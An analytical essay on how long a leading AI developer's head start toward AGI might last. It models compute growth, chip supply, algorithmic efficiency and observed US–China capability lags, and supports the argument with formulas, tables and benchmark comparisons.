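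Export controls can leave a Chinese developer in a similar position even when the factories have chips to sell. Huawei's Horinger data centre, with about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, would need about three and a half years to repeat a three-month run that used all of Colossus 2. At 40% utilisation, it could repeat a smaller run, Astra's estimated pretraining, in about nine and a half months, which is close to the most useful length for a run.

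Building a larger site from Chinese chips would be slow. The Institute for Progress's projection of Huawei's 2026 output amounts to roughly 150,000 to 400,000 H100 equivalents. At that rate, a site with a million H100 equivalents would take Huawei's entire output for 2.5 to 6.5 years. The Chinese government could instead pool chips that companies already own, including Nvidia chips, but these are in many places, so it would need methods for training across several sites more than an American rival would.

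A Chinese developer could get around a ban on chip sales to China by renting a data centre with Nvidia chips in another country, unless the controls also covered remote access. With a large enough site, it would need the same 4 to 5.5 months as an American rival that knew the method. But the United States could press the data centre's owner to cut the developer off partway through the run.

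## How the growth of compute sets the length of a head start

Counting construction months works for a single data centre. Over several years it is easier to start from how fast a rival's compute grows, because a developer with too few chips today will have more next year. Suppose a rival could now do a training run of size C, and its compute grows by a factor g each year. After t years, it can do a run of size C × gᵗ. If the first AGI took R times as much compute as the rival has now, the rival can match that run when

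C × gᵗ = R × C

Cancelling C and taking logarithms gives

t = ln(R) / ln(g)

The table gives the result in months.

| Yearly growth of the rival's compute | Threefold gap | Tenfold gap | Hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 times | 9 | 18 | 37 |
| 3.3 times | 11 | 23 | 46 |
| 2.5 times | 14 | 30 | 60 |
| 1.5 times | 33 | 68 | 136 |

The time a rival needs to close a gap in compute grows with the logarithm of the gap, so a hundredfold gap takes only twice as long to close as a tenfold one. The rival's growth rate also makes a large difference. A rival whose compute grows 2.5-fold a year needs almost as long to close a threefold gap as one growing 4.5-fold a year needs to close an eightfold gap.

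The same formula shows that a delay of t years corresponds to a gap of gᵗ, which is g for a delay of one year. Premise 2, that a rival needs a year or more to match the first AGI's training run, therefore requires a gap of at least 4.5 if the rival's compute grows 4.5-fold a year, but only 2.5 if it grows 2.5-fold. Most of the known gaps between leading developers have been below 4.5.

If g is the growth rate of compute in finished training runs, it already accounts for training time. If g is the growth rate of chips, the rival still has to train and test its model after getting them, which adds roughly 4 to 5.5 months. The formula also assumes smooth growth, but the compute used in training runs increases in large steps. At a growth rate of 4.5-fold a year, the formula gives 17 months for GPT-4's eightfold lead over PaLM, but Google, which had been able to prepare a larger model since 2022,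 announced one after nine months.

### Matching the first AGI and catching its owner

The table shows when a rival could repeat the run that produced the first AGI. By then, the leader will have more compute as well. To draw level with the leader, the rival has to grow faster, and the time it needs is

t = ln(R) / (ln(rival's growth) − ln(leader's growth))

If the leader has ten times as much compute as its rival and both grow their compute 4.5-fold a year, the rival can train its own copy of the first AGI after 18 months. By then the leader's compute has also grown tenfold, so the gap is still tenfold. It will stay tenfold as long as their growth rates are equal. If the leader's growth drops to 2.5-fold a year while the rival's stays at 4.5-fold, the rival will have as much compute as the leader after almost four years.

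Even when the gap in compute is small, a follower can take much longer to catch the leader than to reach the leader's current level. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.5 times Anthropic's total compute. If their compute grows at the same rate as their spending, fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI, Anthropic would reach OpenAI's end-of-2025 level in about three and a half months but would take 17 months to catch up with OpenAI.

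Premise 2 is about when a rival matches the first AGI, because that ends the leader's monopoly on the capability. Whether the lead still matters after that depends on what the leader can do with its additional compute, which premise 4 covers.

When compute grows more slowly, a rival with a fixed share of the leader's compute takes longer to reach the amount the leader had at the first AGI. A rival that always has a tenth of the leader's compute needs 30 months instead of 18 if growth falls from 4.5-fold to 2.5-fold a year. But some rivals buy as much compute as the leader, only a year later. After several years of slower growth, such a rival is still 12 months behind, and the leader has 2.5 times its compute instead of 4.5 times. The slowdown would lengthen this rival's wait only during the transition to slower growth. For example, if a chip shortage cut everyone's growth from 4.5-fold to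 2.5-fold a year on the day of the first AGI, the leader would start with 4.5 times the rival's compute, and the rival would need 20 months to reach that amount.

### How fast compute is growing

The figure of 4.5 is the middle of a range from the researcher You, who estimates that the compute used in the largest language-model training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, but warns that the data on closed models are thin after early 2025. Part of this growth came from longer runs, and without that part Epoch AI's fivefold trend becomes about 3.6-fold. Developers can't keep lengthening their runs, so the slower rate matters for how long a lead lasts. A rival needs 22 months to close a tenfold gap at 3.6-fold growth, compared with 17 at fivefold.

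The largest known training runs have recently grown even more slowly. Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in early 2025, and GPT-6 Astra took perhaps 8 × 10²⁶ about 19 months later. Growth of 4.5-fold a year would have brought the largest run to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then. Another developer may have done a run that large in secret, but OpenAI's own runs have also grown by less than 4.5-fold a year. Astra's estimated compute is 38 times that of GPT-4, which came three and a half years earlier, so growth averaged a little under threefold a year.

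The supply of chips puts a firmer limit on growth. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when developers rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. There are signs of a further slowdown since then, but they are not statistically significant and may just reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips.

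The total stock of chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. This is faster than sales have grown, because of the surge in 2023. For example, if yearly sales are 1, 6, 15 and 37.5 units, the stock goes from 1 to 7, 22 and 59.5. It grows 3.1-fold in the third year and 2.7-fold in the fourth, gradually approaching the 2.5-fold growth of sales. Growth in the real stock seems to be slowing in the same way. The stock tripled in 2025, and its latest yearly growth was 2.6-fold, according to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

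Individual machines have improved at a similar rate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 systems built since 2019 and finds that performance doubled every nine months, or grew about 2.5-fold a year. Hardware costs and power needs both doubled every year. So better hardware raised performance per dollar by only about a quarter each year, and the rest of the growth came from spending more money.

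### Why developers have outgrown the market

OpenAI reported 0.2 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. By You's estimate, this is equivalent to about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100s, or roughly fourfold growth a year. OpenAI could grow faster than the world's stock of AI chips because it used only a small part of that stock. Even at the end of 2025 its share was about 10 to 15%, and most of the rest belonged to companies running recommendation systems, cloud services and smaller models. A developer whose revenue is rising quickly can outbid these companies.

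This can't continue for long. In You's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute, and their compute grows fourfold a year while the total grows threefold. They have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow hardly any faster than the total. The chip industry has also been increasing its AI output partly by shifting factory capacity from other kinds of chips, and that capacity will run out too.

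Keeping up fourfold growth would then require the whole industry's spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year. You expects that spending to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output, and thinks it could keep doubling only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. The companies that pay for most of it are already near the limit of what they can fund from their own income. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They can borrow more, but lenders will want to see returns.

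The limit would affect the leader first. Suppose the leader has 40% of the world's AI compute and a rival has 4%, while the total grows 2.5-fold a year. The leader can't grow much faster than the total, because its share can increase at most 2.5 times, to 100%. The rival still has room to grow fourfold a year by taking chips from smaller users. If it does, and the leader's share stays at 40%, the rival catches up in just under five years. That is much too slow to threaten a one-year head start, but a tenfold gap is harder to preserve once the leader is very large. The leader would have to spend money keeping chips away from the rival as well as buying them for itself.

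### What a slowdown would do to capabilities

If compute grew more slowly, AI models would probably improve more slowly too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates the size of this effect using time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. OpenAI's compute for research and development also grew at a steady rate.

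Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) begin with two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is the training compute, and A is the efficiency gained from better algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. In the second equation, which describes how fast algorithms improve, E is the compute used for experiments, λ is how strongly experiments speed up research, and β is how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out.

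If compute for experiments grows steadily, the rate of algorithmic progress settles at λ/β times the growth rate of that compute. If training compute grows at the same rate, effective compute grows at 1 + λ/β times that rate. All these rates are logarithmic, so halving fourfold growth gives twofold growth. Since time horizons and compute both grew steadily, the function F has to be a power law. The growth rate of the time horizon is therefore proportional to that of compute, and halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the time horizon.

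To check this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models in each family vary in size but were trained with nearly the same methods, so their differences come mostly from compute. A single slope relating compute to time horizon explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within the families, and 95% after a correction for small models having been trained on more data than their size called for. Most of these time horizons are inferred from other tests. The line also flattens somewhat for the largest models, and with only two families, Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive.

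They then applied the rule to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which compute grows at about the old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under these forecasts, models reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. If the models have to succeed 80% of the time, they reach the one-month milestone seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the period of slower growth. If the flattening among the largest models is real, even a one-week horizon at 50% reliability arrives seven years late instead of two.

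The dates assume a seven-month doubling time, and progress has been faster since, so the dates are probably too late. The proportional rule is more useful here. It suggests that if compute growth halves for everyone, a rival that would have needed six months to reach the leader's time horizon would need a year. With human researchers added to the model, halving compute growth cuts growth in time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But the model assumes that compute is what limits algorithmic research. If AI researchers could find better algorithms without more chips, capabilities could improve faster even as compute growth slowed.

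The paper also converts a compute gap into a capability gap, using an estimated slope of about 0.45. At that slope, a developer with ten times the training compute and the same methods has a time horizon about 2.8 times as long. If time horizons double every seven months, that is a lead of about 10 and a half months. This is much shorter than the 18 months in the first table because time horizons depend on algorithms as well as chips.

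### Better methods and who gets them

If better methods multiply the efficiency of training by a factor a each year, and the rival has access to them, its effective compute grows by g × a. The formula becomes

t = ln(R) / (ln(g) + ln(a))

Estimates of *a*, the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency, are fairly similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three of them. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, which is 2.8-fold growth a year. Amodei guessed fourfold, and a study of open models by Gundlach and colleagues found about threefold. The time-horizon model implies 3.5-fold, but with a confidence interval from about 2 to 37. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, a rival closes a tenfold gap in about 11 months, instead of 18 with compute growth alone. Premise 2 would then require a gap of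 at least 13.5-fold.

A rival doesn't automatically get all of these gains, because developers keep some methods secret. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much a developer could gain from public methods alone. They chose one published model recipe and one public collection of training text for each year, and trained small models on different combinations of the two. From 2019 to 2025, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient, which is a gain of about 1.9 times a year.

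The table shows how many months a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would need to catch up, depending on how much the rival gains from better methods.

| Yearly efficiency gain available to the rival | Compute grows 4.5-fold | Compute grows 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 30 |
| 1.9-fold (public methods) | 13 | 18 |
| 3-fold | 11 | 14 |
| 4-fold | 10 | 12 |

So secrecy may delay the rival less than one would expect. When compute grows rapidly, a rival that learns only what is public waits about two months longer than one that keeps up with a threefold gain. However, Patel and Han's figures cover only pretraining, and their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, many millions of times less than a leading model. Patel and Han think better recipes have mainly helped by making very large runs possible, since they keep training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Experiments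 with small models can't measure that benefit. A rival that suddenly gets 100,000 chips might not know how to use them in one run.

A new method doesn't help every developer in the same way, even when they all have it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects. More developers can reach a given level of performance because it costs less (the access effect), and each developer can get better performance from the compute it already has (the performance effect). Suppose a leader trains with 10²⁷ FLOP, a rival trains with 10²⁶, and a new method triples efficiency for both. The rival's effective compute rises to 3 × 10²⁶ and the leader's to 3 × 10²⁷. Both can do things they couldn't do before, but the leader still has ten times as much effective compute.

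The access effect shortens the time a rival needs to match the first AGI, but because of the performance effect, the rival may still not catch up with that AGI's owner. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that the biggest spenders will tend to discover new capabilities first, even as older ones spread. A shared method therefore weakens premises 2 and 3 but does not settle premise 4.

Some methods help large developers more. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP but 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. If the benefit grows evenly between those scales, the technique turns a tenfold gap in compute into a 13-fold gap in effective compute. But it adds only about half a month to the 11 months the rival needs to match the first AGI, because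 the rival also benefits more as its training runs get bigger.

A method that only the leader has, by contrast, multiplies the gap. If the leader has ten times the compute and a secret method that triples efficiency, its effective lead is 30-fold. A rival whose effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year needs 16 months to match it, five more than if the leader had no secret method. The extra five months disappear as soon as the rival learns the method, through a leak or its own research.

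### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI may have had a gain of this kind in 2026. The evidence is its pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any post-training. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so a model with a perplexity of 5 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between five equally likely tokens.

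In November, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Perplexity fell by roughly 2% a year in the first period and 14% a year in the second.

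The early part of the record is as strange as the later part. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 was hardly better at prediction than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training and reasoning, and rapid progress in pretraining resumed only with GPT-5.3. Measurement error could explain part of this pattern. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, which may affect the comparison. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small.

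METR's estimate of the acceleration also depends on how one draws the trend lines. In a later update, it ranges from fourfold to tenfold, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). Capability indexes that combine many tests show no matching break. Three METR researchers hypothesize that OpenAI's models have differed in how well they use long outputs, such as written-out reasoning, and that progress on this can raise test scores when the loss barely changes.

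A sharp fall in loss at OpenAI could come from more compute, which a rival can buy, rather than from a secret method. LessWrong commenter gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem in about March 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and use chips it already had. On this account, OpenAI needed no recent breakthrough and was catching up to what its research and chips already allowed, and perhaps to its competitors.

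Anthropic's data fit this explanation reasonably well. In December, its chief science officer responded with the company's own loss curve (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's. METR thinks this may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was almost flat. The two companies measured loss on different texts, so the curves can't be used to tell which is ahead. If the acceleration was a private gain, Anthropic may have made it too.

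Publishing the curve does not reveal what caused the gain. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Competitors learn that large improvements in pretraining are possible and may therefore spend more on looking for them, but they still have to find the data, methods and settings that produced the gain.

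In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. Among models with equally good pretraining, capability rose about half as fast (range 35 to 75%) as at the open-weight frontier. If the same holds for the leading companies, a rival that made no further progress in pretraining could still improve at about half the normal speed through post-training.

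One company seems to have had an earlier gain to itself for a time. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, reports that OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's capability index roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's speedup to AI agents helping with research, but nostalgebraist suspects that it came from the same improvement in training for reasoning, arriving a year or so later. OpenAI led the index in the meantime. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either company sped up, and once both had, it did so again and therefore caught up.

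## What past compute gaps have been worth

Chinese developers offer the best available test of premise 3, that no rival can reach the same capability with much less compute. They have worked for years with far less compute than the leading American companies, often about a tenth as much, and several organisations track how far behind their models are. The average lag has been about seven months. If compute were the only thing that made models better, a tenfold gap should have produced a lag of about a year and a half.

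### Measuring a lag in months

The seven-month figure comes from Epoch AI's capability index. Epoch AI finds that every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by 4 to 14 months. These figures run to December 2025.

For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model released by then and finds the last day on which the best American model was no more than one point better. In mid-December 2025, the best Chinese models scored about 145.3. OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April, had scored 146.8, and no earlier American model was clearly above the Chinese ones, so the lag was eight months. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, then drops suddenly, so the figure for a single date depends a lot on who released a model last.

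Epoch AI puts the lag of open-weight models at only four months for January to May 2026, and at three months for 2023 to October 2025. This is shorter than the lag for Chinese models, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, largely because the rule for catching up is more lenient. Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from random samples of the test results, and counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the older leader in at least 5% of these recalculations. If the best estimate of the open model's score has to be higher than the leader's, the lag in 2026 is six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, and the best models have gained about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months of progress.

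All these lags are measured backward from the follower's latest model to the time when the leader was equally good, but a head start runs forward from the leader's release until a follower matches it. Chinese developers took at least eight months to match three important American models, judging by the scores and dates that Epoch AI lists.

| American model | Score | First Chinese model to match it | Months |
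|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.0 | A model released in May 2024 | 14 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 147.3 | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026), 148.2 | 9 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 150.0 | Kimi K2.6 (April 2026), 151.6 | 8 |

The scores are uncertain by several points, so any of these times could be off by a few months. The next lag may be no shorter. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) estimates a score of 161 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. The trend for Chinese models as a whole reaches that score in March 2027, 11 months later. The trends for the two fastest-improving Chinese companies, Moonshot and Z.ai, reach it in late December 2026, a little under nine months after the release.

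### What the choice of tests hides

Much of the news about the AI gap between the United States and China reports it in scores rather than months. Stanford's AI Index compares the best American and Chinese scores on the same test at the same date. Bloomberg Intelligence, which makes a similar comparison of overall performance, found that the gap had fallen to 6% in June 2026 from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that the gap was about 3% by October.

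These percentages can't be converted into months without knowing how hard the tests are. The American government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), deals with this by estimating a capability θ for every model and a difficulty δ for every task. The chance that a model solves a task is

1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A given difference in θ multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task. CAISI rescales θ so that 200 points triple the odds. In its tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of success were about 12.5 times V4 Pro's. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves 99% of the time, V4 Pro would succeed 89% of the time, and the two would seem close. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 Pro would succeed only 7% of the time.

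The individual results show the same pattern. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, GPT-5.5 scored 96% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 90%. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, they scored 78% and 44%. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, at roughly the level of GPT-5. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model seemed only two months behind. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants to stay ahead of China, but it committed to its set of tests before seeing the results.

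Estimates of how far a single model lags can vary widely by benchmark, as they did for Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) describes how the model upset estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind. Kimi K3 ranked first in a comparison of front-end code, which produces the visible part of websites. But on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level maths problems, it scored about 39%, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models came close to 90%, as The Decoder reports. scaling01's analysis put it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary version of Epoch AI's index.

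If AGI means doing most intellectual work, a follower has to match the leader even in the subjects where the follower is weak, so the longer estimates are more relevant. Even those may be too short, since American companies don't always release their best models. The lag may also be growing again. Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

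### The lag that compute predicts

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes Chinese companies and developers of open models as having about a tenth of the compute of their leading competitors. In 2025, Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. When compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a tenfold gap corresponds to a lag of 18 months. A gap of only 2.4-fold would give a lag of seven months.

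Followers also benefit from better methods, which explains part of the discrepancy. The last column below assumes that everyone's efficiency triples each year.

| Compute gap | Predicted lag from compute alone | Predicted lag with shared methods |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 times | 7 months | 4 months |
| 3.5 times | 10 months | 6 months |
| 8 times | 17 months | 10 months |
| 10 times | 18 months | 11 months |

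If developers share methods, a tenfold compute gap predicts a lag of 11 months. That is not far from CAISI's figure of eight months, or from the eight and nine months that Chinese developers took to match GPT-5 and o3. An average lag of seven months would fit a 4.6-fold gap, which leaves roughly a factor of two unexplained. That discrepancy disappears if Parrack is right that a leading American developer has only 3.5 times as much compute as a leading Chinese one. But if compute grows only threefold a year, as it has in OpenAI's largest runs, a tenfold gap predicts a lag of almost 13 months, and the discrepancy is larger.

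The formula also assumes that followers catch up partly by training with more compute each year. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that the best Chinese models' training compute hardly grew in 2025. Training DeepSeek-R1 took 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP in January 2025. Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ a year later, yet it scored about nine points higher. That gain equals nearly eight months of progress at the frontier, with less than 1.5 times the compute. The estimates may miss some of the compute for post-training, which was growing quickly, but it seems clear that most of the improvement came from better methods and data.

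### Why the lag is shorter than the gap suggests

The American companies spend much of their compute on serving users, so their total compute overstates what they put into a model. This can't be the whole explanation, because the gaps in training compute are just as large. The table compares pairs of models for which Epoch AI lists both a score and an estimate of training compute. The pairs are not a representative sample, and several of the compute estimates are speculative.

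| Gap in training compute | Model with more compute | Model with less compute | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Qwen3-Max (Sep 2025) | Qwen3-235B-Thinking (Jul 2025) | −0.9 |
| 8 times | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Feb 2025) | DeepSeek-R1 update (May 2025) | −0.2 |
| 14 times | GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | Qwen3-235B-Thinking (Jul 2025) | +4.2 |
| 84 times | GPT-4 (Mar 2023) | Qwen-14B (Sep 2023) | +13.6 |
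| 104 times | Grok 4 (Jul 2025) | Qwen3-235B-Thinking (Jul 2025) | +1.6 |

Three months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released, DeepSeek matched it with an eighth of the training compute.

Another possibility is that the tests overstate the followers' abilities. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers train more specifically for the public ones. CAISI's evaluation gives some idea of the size of this effect. Kimi K2.6, released in the month of the evaluation, was about five months behind on Epoch AI's index, while CAISI put DeepSeek's model eight months behind. Private tests might therefore add up to three months to the lag, although these are different models and CAISI calculated the lag differently. Three more months would account for most of the difference between the average lag and the 11 months predicted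 for a tenfold compute gap.

Leaders may also waste compute. Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size, and Grok 4 scored only 1.6 points more than a Chinese model that used about a hundredth of the compute. But waste doesn't explain why GPT-5, a deliberately economical model, scored only 4.2 points more than that Chinese model despite using 14 times as much compute. At the usual rate of progress, a 4.2-point gain takes less than four months.

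The remaining explanation is copying, but we can't separate its effect from the followers' own skill with these data. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that training on a stronger model's outputs narrows a tenfold gap severalfold, which would be enough to cover the unexplained factor of two. A clean test would need a follower known not to have copied, or leaders that suddenly made copying impossible. American companies began cracking down on copying in 2026, but Ahmed cites both the crackdown and export controls as reasons Chinese models may fall behind, so we couldn't tell which one caused a longer lag.

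### Compute or skill

The most thorough attempt to separate compute from skill is by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They collected the scores of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. They then fitted the equation

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

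Here y is the score after a correction for guessing, and C is the training compute. The period term covers improvements in method that everyone shares. The developer term is a company's lasting advantage over others with the same compute, its "secret sauce", and the remainder is what is specific to one model. The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds of success by 2.2. The other terms can also be expressed as compute. For example, a developer term of ν has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(ν/β).

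Compute is the largest factor in the performance of frontier models. The best model of the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30%, and the best of the last was GPT-4.5, which scored 85%. Mertens and colleagues calculate that GPT-4.5 took about 5,000 times as much compute, and that the extra compute alone would account for more than the whole improvement. Compute explains 77% of the earlier model's performance and 88% of the later one's. Shared progress in methods was worth a factor of 7.5 over the period.

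The factor of 5,000 is doubtful, though. It implies that GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is roughly 60 times the estimate in Epoch AI's list and 8 times what Epoch AI's later comparison with Grok 4 suggests. Mertens and colleagues had to rely on an outside website's guesses of the compute used for the large closed models. With the same β, compute would account for almost 90% of the improvement using the higher of Epoch AI's two figures, and about 60% using the lower. Overstated compute could also explain why GPT-4.5 seems so inefficient in their analysis. When they leave out all the models with guessed compute, compute is still the main reason for improvement at the frontier, so that conclusion is probably right even if the exact percentages are wrong.

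Developers also differ greatly in efficiency. Mertens and colleagues find that Microsoft gets as much from its compute as small developers would get from 60.5 times the amount, while the figure for DeepSeek is only 2.3. OpenAI comes to about 10, Anthropic to 9 and Google to 6, but the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are too uncertain to show any advantage over small developers. The largest factors need some caution because help from a stronger "teacher" model counts towards a developer's efficiency, so the factors include some copying. There is also weak evidence that developers of small models look more efficient, perhaps because experiments are easier at small scale.

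The study provides no evidence that DeepSeek made up for its lack of chips by being unusually efficient. But it leaves out reasoning models, where DeepSeek came closest to OpenAI, and it ends just as the Chinese companies began to improve quickly.

The dominance of compute supports Premise 3 less than it seems to. A rival that wants to match the first AGI only needs to reach a fixed level that someone else has already reached, not advance the frontier, and the study finds that methods matter a great deal for reaching fixed levels. The compute that major developers needed for a score of 15% fell 50-fold in little more than two years, with shared progress and secret sauce contributing about equally. With small developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold. The 50-fold figure somewhat overstates the drop, because the model that sets the later record, Nvidia's Minitron 4B, is a cut-down version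 of a larger one whose training compute isn't counted. A score of 15% is also far from AGI, and savings may be easier to find at such a low level.

### Gaps of 3, 10 and 100

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, has a rule of thumb that a threefold compute gap doesn't matter, a tenfold gap matters about as much as technical brilliance, and a hundredfold gap is crucial.

The study's figures allow a rough check. Even within one company, some models use compute far better than others. Mertens and colleagues find a 41-fold difference in efficiency between the models at the 90th and 10th percentiles. If these differences follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the model with more compute gets the higher score, when two equally skilled developers release models at the same time, is

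- 70% for a threefold gap
- 87% for a tenfold gap
- 99% for a hundredfold gap

So a threefold gap matters, but the developer with less compute would still win nearly a third of the time. For example, of the two Qwen3 models in the table above, the one with three times the compute scored slightly lower, probably because it wasn't the version trained for long reasoning.

The study supports Nesov's comparison of a tenfold compute gap with technical brilliance. Among the major developers it covers, the most efficient gets about 27 times as much out of its compute as the least efficient, so an exceptionally good developer could overcome a tenfold disadvantage, but an average one could not.

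Hundredfold gaps in compute have had mixed results. In 2023, GPT-4 had 84 times the compute of Qwen-14B and led by almost 14 points, which was more than two years of progress at the slower pace of models without reasoning. In July 2025, a 104-fold gap gave Grok 4 almost no lead, partly because new reasoning methods that needed little compute had just spread. A hundredfold gap may be crucial only while everyone uses much the same methods.

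By this standard, the usual twofold or threefold gaps between the leading American developers' largest runs are too small to decide who is ahead.

### After GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 tested how much advantage a company's largest training run yet would give it over close competitors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with those already on the market. The table shows some of the results beside the best score by an Anthropic model.

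| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-6 Astra | Best Anthropic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar games | 99.9% | 30.2% (Opus 5) |
| AutomationBench | Professional work | 41.4% | 31.4% (Fable 5.1) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Expert-level maths | 97.6% | 87.8% (Fable 5.1) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding | 57.9% | 55.8% (Fable 5.1) |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | Coding | 53.3% | 53.5% (Fable 5) |
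| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert knowledge | 57.2% | 65.0% (Fable 5.1) |
| Artificial Analysis index | A mix of tests | 61.2 | 65.7 (Fable 5.1) |

Astra was far ahead on unfamiliar games, even going by the lower score it got under ARC Prize's standard conditions. It was about level with Anthropic in coding. On the last two tests, Anthropic was already ahead the day Astra came out.

Anthropic released its next model, Claude Fable 5.2, on 9 November, 67 days after Astra. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports record scores on a variety of outside benchmarks. On benchmarks where Fable 5.2 beat Astra's record, OpenAI's lead had lasted less than ten weeks. A score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 leaves almost no room for improvement, so that test can no longer show who is ahead.

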